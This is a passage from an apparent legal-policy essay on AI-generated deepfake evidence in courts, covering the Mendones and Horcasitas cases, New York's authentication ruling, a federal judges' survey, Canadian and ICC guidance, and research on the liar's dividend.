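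The dissenting judges thought the majority was guarding against a forgery that had not happened. Judge Troutman pointed out that no one had used the word "deepfake" in the family court. Judge Singas argued that software available by 2022 could not have produced such videos. The videos showed objects that police later found in a locked bedroom with no camera, and one video, dated shortly after the girl's vaccinations, included a remark about an injection. Wilson replied that the likelihood of forgery did not matter, because the agency had to show that the videos were reliable and had not done so.

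*Amyda* and *Matter of M.S.* differ on how much a match between a video and the real world proves. The likelihood ratio measures this as the number by which a match multiplies the odds that the video is genuine. If a genuine video always matches the room, and a fake made from photographs of the room matches it 90% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.1. If the video shows an object the forger could not have seen, and a fake would include it by luck one time in 100, the ratio is 100. Wilson's warning is right about the living room but much weaker for the objects in the locked bedroom. In *Amyda*, the value of the tattoo and the bedroom as evidence depends on who else knew what they looked like.

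The ruling is also less of a response to AI than it first appears. The majority relied mainly on a 1999 decision in which the same court found a grocery store's robbery video inadequately authenticated, even though the owner gave the tape to the police within two weeks and an officer confirmed the store's layout. The court was therefore strict about video long before AI could generate it. Wilson also wrote that the agency could have authenticated the videos with better testimony, and that matching details can still help authenticate a video.

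Lawyers may treat the decision as a new rule anyway. Richard Dollinger, a retired judge, writes that the court appears to have created one (Dollinger 2026, *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*). Defence lawyers have called the decision a "clarion call" and said that it requires a change in tactics (Daley 2026, *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards*). If New York lawyers expect judges to exclude recordings that nobody can vouch for, those recordings will lose value in negotiations even if judges would admit them.

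### Fakes that reached a court

Judges who resist baseless claims of fakery may still admit fakes. The best-documented attempt to use fake evidence was in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case in which the plaintiffs represented themselves. They submitted videos of a supposed witness, and in September 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that two of the videos were AI-generated.

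The judge had a genuine video of the same witness for comparison. In the fakes, the accent, pauses and gestures were different, the speech was flat, and the lips did not match the words. The face hardly moved, and its expressions repeated every few seconds. One file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, although the plaintiffs' account depended on features introduced with the iPhone 15. In a separate photograph, someone had pasted a man in colour into a black-and-white image from a doorbell camera.

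Judge Kolakowski ended the lawsuit as a sanction, partly to deter others. Capra called the main exhibit one of the worst deepfakes ever and doubted that Kolakowski could have caught a better one. A forger who used a newer generator and checked the metadata would remove most of the clues. Comparing the exhibit with a genuine video would still help, but only where one exists.

A successful fake can leave little trace. In the Texas case where an informant's fake recordings led a grand jury to indict an innocent person, the docket shows only that prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the case, without giving a reason. The details came out in open court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Researchers who looked into the case for the federal courts describe the recordings as false but do not mention AI, so they may have been ordinary forgeries.

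Fake text messages can do harm before a trial. In Florida, a woman spent two days in jail for violating a protective order after an ex-boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate messages from her. "No one verified the evidence," she told reporters, according to CivAI. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, expects the same problem with cloned voices, because a judge who hears a threatening message will sign a restraining order "every single time". The judge may hear from only one side, has little time and knows that refusing could get someone hurt, so even a judge who distrusts recordings has good reason to act on one.

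*State v. Horcasitas* in Arizona suggests that people can be moved by a video they know is artificial. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting another driver. At sentencing, the victim's family played a video in which an AI likeness of the dead man forgave Horcasitas in words his sister had imagined. Everyone knew AI had made the video, but the judge praised it as genuine, treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart, and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years.

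On 30 September 2026, an Arizona appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing (Bontke (2026), in *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*). The judges held that disclosing the video's origin did not fix the problem, because the video still presented the sister's words as the victim's own (Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*). Nobody offered the video as a real recording, so it was not fabricated evidence. But if a trained judge gave too much weight to a video disclosed as AI-made, jurors may struggle to discount one that only might be fake.

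### How many judges have met the problem

The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, conducted the January 2026 survey in which only 15 federal judges reported a deepfake challenge. The Center invited every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, along with the judges of two specialised courts. Of those invited, 931 (45%) replied.

Those 15 judges reported 24 to 28 challenges during 2024 and 2025. If the judges who did not reply saw challenges at the same rate, the federal courts had roughly 50 to 60 in two years. That estimate is probably too high, because judges who had seen a challenge had more reason to reply. Even 60 would be tiny for courts that close about 400,000 civil cases a year. Most of the 15 judges saw challenges only in civil cases.

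Of the 889 judges who had never faced a challenge, 487 (55%) wanted a new rule. Of the 15 who had faced one, only five did. That group is too small to show that experience reassures judges. If both groups held the same views, five or fewer of the 15 would want a rule about 8% of the time.

The judges' answers about what a challenger must show matter more for the liar's dividend. Of the 679 who described a showing, 42% would accept some minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, and 35% would accept an argument giving a reason for suspicion. Only 3% would insist on an expert. So about three-quarters would look into a claim that costs the challenger very little to make. They might still admit the item without making its proponent pay for an expert, but judges who applied the first step of draft Rule 901(c) this way would make baseless denials cheap.

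The survey missed settlements won with fakes and challenges that no judge heard about. Researchers at the Center found that disputes over possible fakes do not always lead to a filing or a ruling. When they searched the docket of one case that a judge had named, they found no sign of a dispute.

Judge Erica Yew of California knows of no repository where judges can report faked evidence, and thinks such fakery happens "much more frequently than is reported publicly". Experts may miss fakes too. Hany Farid, a professor who builds tools for spotting deepfakes, said in July 2026 that deepfakes had become good enough to evade those tools (Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026)).

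*Mendones* is therefore weak evidence of how common fakes are. One discovery suggests about two attempts if judges catch half of all fakes, but about a hundred if they catch one in a hundred. The fakes they catch are also the clumsy ones, so judges who learn from published cases will learn to look for flaws that better forgers have already removed.

### Advice to judges on handling doubt

In 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, made up of the country's senior judges, published guidance on AI and deepfake evidence. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the guidance as a non-binding explanation of how existing law applies. The Council warns judges about both fabricated evidence and false claims of fabrication. It advises them not to accept a claim of fabrication merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss one without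 considering it. A challenger should point to something specific, such as unexplained edits, gaps in a file's history, a missing original or someone's motive to fabricate.

The Council asks judges to treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions. Reliability is whether a court can reasonably depend on an item for the purpose at hand, and weight is how much the item matters alongside the other evidence. Separating them is especially useful in Canada, where the test for authentication is easy to meet. The Council points out that logs can show nobody changed a file after it was saved, but cannot show that its content was real to begin with.

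Judges should also listen for evasive language from the witness who presents a recording. "I received this video from another person" establishes who has the file, but not that anyone can vouch for what it shows. The Council regards commercial detectors as useful for screening but too unreliable to settle whether a recording is authentic. It also cautions judges against judging authenticity by eye, since the flaws that expose today's fakes may disappear. Judge Kolakowski spotted the fake videos in *Mendones* by eye, so a judge who follows this advice will need the file's history or another witness to detect similar fakes.

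Dashti, writing in November 2026, proposes a procedure for the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. Such trials increasingly depend on videos from social media. In 2017, the court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, over executions shown in online videos. Dashti uses the term "synthetic doubt" for an objection that an item of evidence may be AI-made. No chamber of the court has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind.

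Under Dashti's procedure, the proponent would first explain where an item came from and how it was preserved, in as much detail as its importance warrants. An opponent who wanted closer scrutiny would then have to give a concrete reason, such as inconsistent metadata or conflicting versions, and not just say that anyone can fake a video. If the reason were good, the judges would respond in proportion to it, with measures ranging from ordering production of the original file to hearing an expert. They would exclude the item only in exceptional cases.

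The main obstacle is that the court's founding treaty forbids placing any burden of rebuttal on the accused. Dashti argues that having to give a reason for an objection is different from having to prove fakery, and compares giving a reason to the existing duty to give notice of an alibi. This requirement is less demanding than draft Rule 901(c), which requires evidence of fabrication. The bar would drop further if the prosecution held the original file and the accused could not examine it, because otherwise the prosecution could defeat an objection by withholding the material needed to support it.

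Dashti also treats a missing provenance record as normally neutral. That is right for footage filmed in Libya in 2017, when ordinary phones didn't sign their videos, but it will become less right as more phones do.

### Admission and weight

Outside New York, the rules on admitting digital evidence have stayed the same. A party who wants a recording excluded usually has to point to something specific about that recording. But most claims of fakery aim to reduce the weight jurors give an item, and judges have been less consistent about which of these claims jurors may hear. The judge in *Reffitt* allowed baseless questions about AI. The judge in *Martinez* left the defendant free to tell the jury that the wiretaps were fake. In *Amyda*, the defence argued at trial, without evidence, that the video was a deepfake, and the Iowa appeals court treated the question as one for the jury.

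Other judges have stopped such arguments. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites *Peterson* in its note to draft Rule 901(c) as proof that judges can already control the liar's dividend. Judges do have that power, but *Reffitt* shows that they do not always use it.

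It is hard to tell from verdicts how well these arguments work, because jurors deliberate in private and rarely have to give reasons. Many doubts also would not change the result. In the $100,000 dispute, a plaintiff whose p falls from 0.9 to 0.74 still wins under the ordinary civil standard. Judges could therefore watch hundreds of such trials without noticing that distrust was growing.

Criminal cases are more sensitive to distrust of recordings. Courts put no number on reasonable doubt, but suppose that jurors convict only if they are at least 95% sure. If the other evidence puts the chance of guilt at 70%, a trusted recording with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises it to just over 95%, and they convict. If distrust leads them to cut the ratio to 4.8, the chance is about 92%, and they acquit. Growing distrust should therefore appear first in criminal acquittals, unless prosecutors anticipate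 it and offer better plea deals or drop weaker cases. The convictions in *Reffitt* and *Amyda* show only that the argument failed in those two cases.

An experiment can directly measure how a claim of fakery changes the weight jurors give a genuine recording. Two groups of mock jurors would get the same recording, but only one would hear a lawyer call it fake. The difference between the groups' verdicts is the liar's dividend, the advantage a party gains by calling real evidence fake. A third group could hear the lawyer's claim and then the judge's instruction to ignore it, which would show whether this usual remedy works.

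*The Liar's Dividend*, by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno in the *American Political Science Review*, describes five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals and then saw a possible response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story fake kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The false claim helped when the scandal was reported in writing but largely failed when it was shown on video.

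Those experiments came before the current video generators, and people who have seen what the new tools can do may be more willing to believe that a video is fake. In the listening tests that compared 2021 with 2026, people called more genuine speech fake in the later year. Jurors also differ from survey respondents because they hear the other side's lawyer answer the accusation. If jurors resemble the people in the experiments, the liar's dividend is largest for text messages, emails and other documents. These make up much of the evidence in ordinary disputes, and people could forge them without AI.
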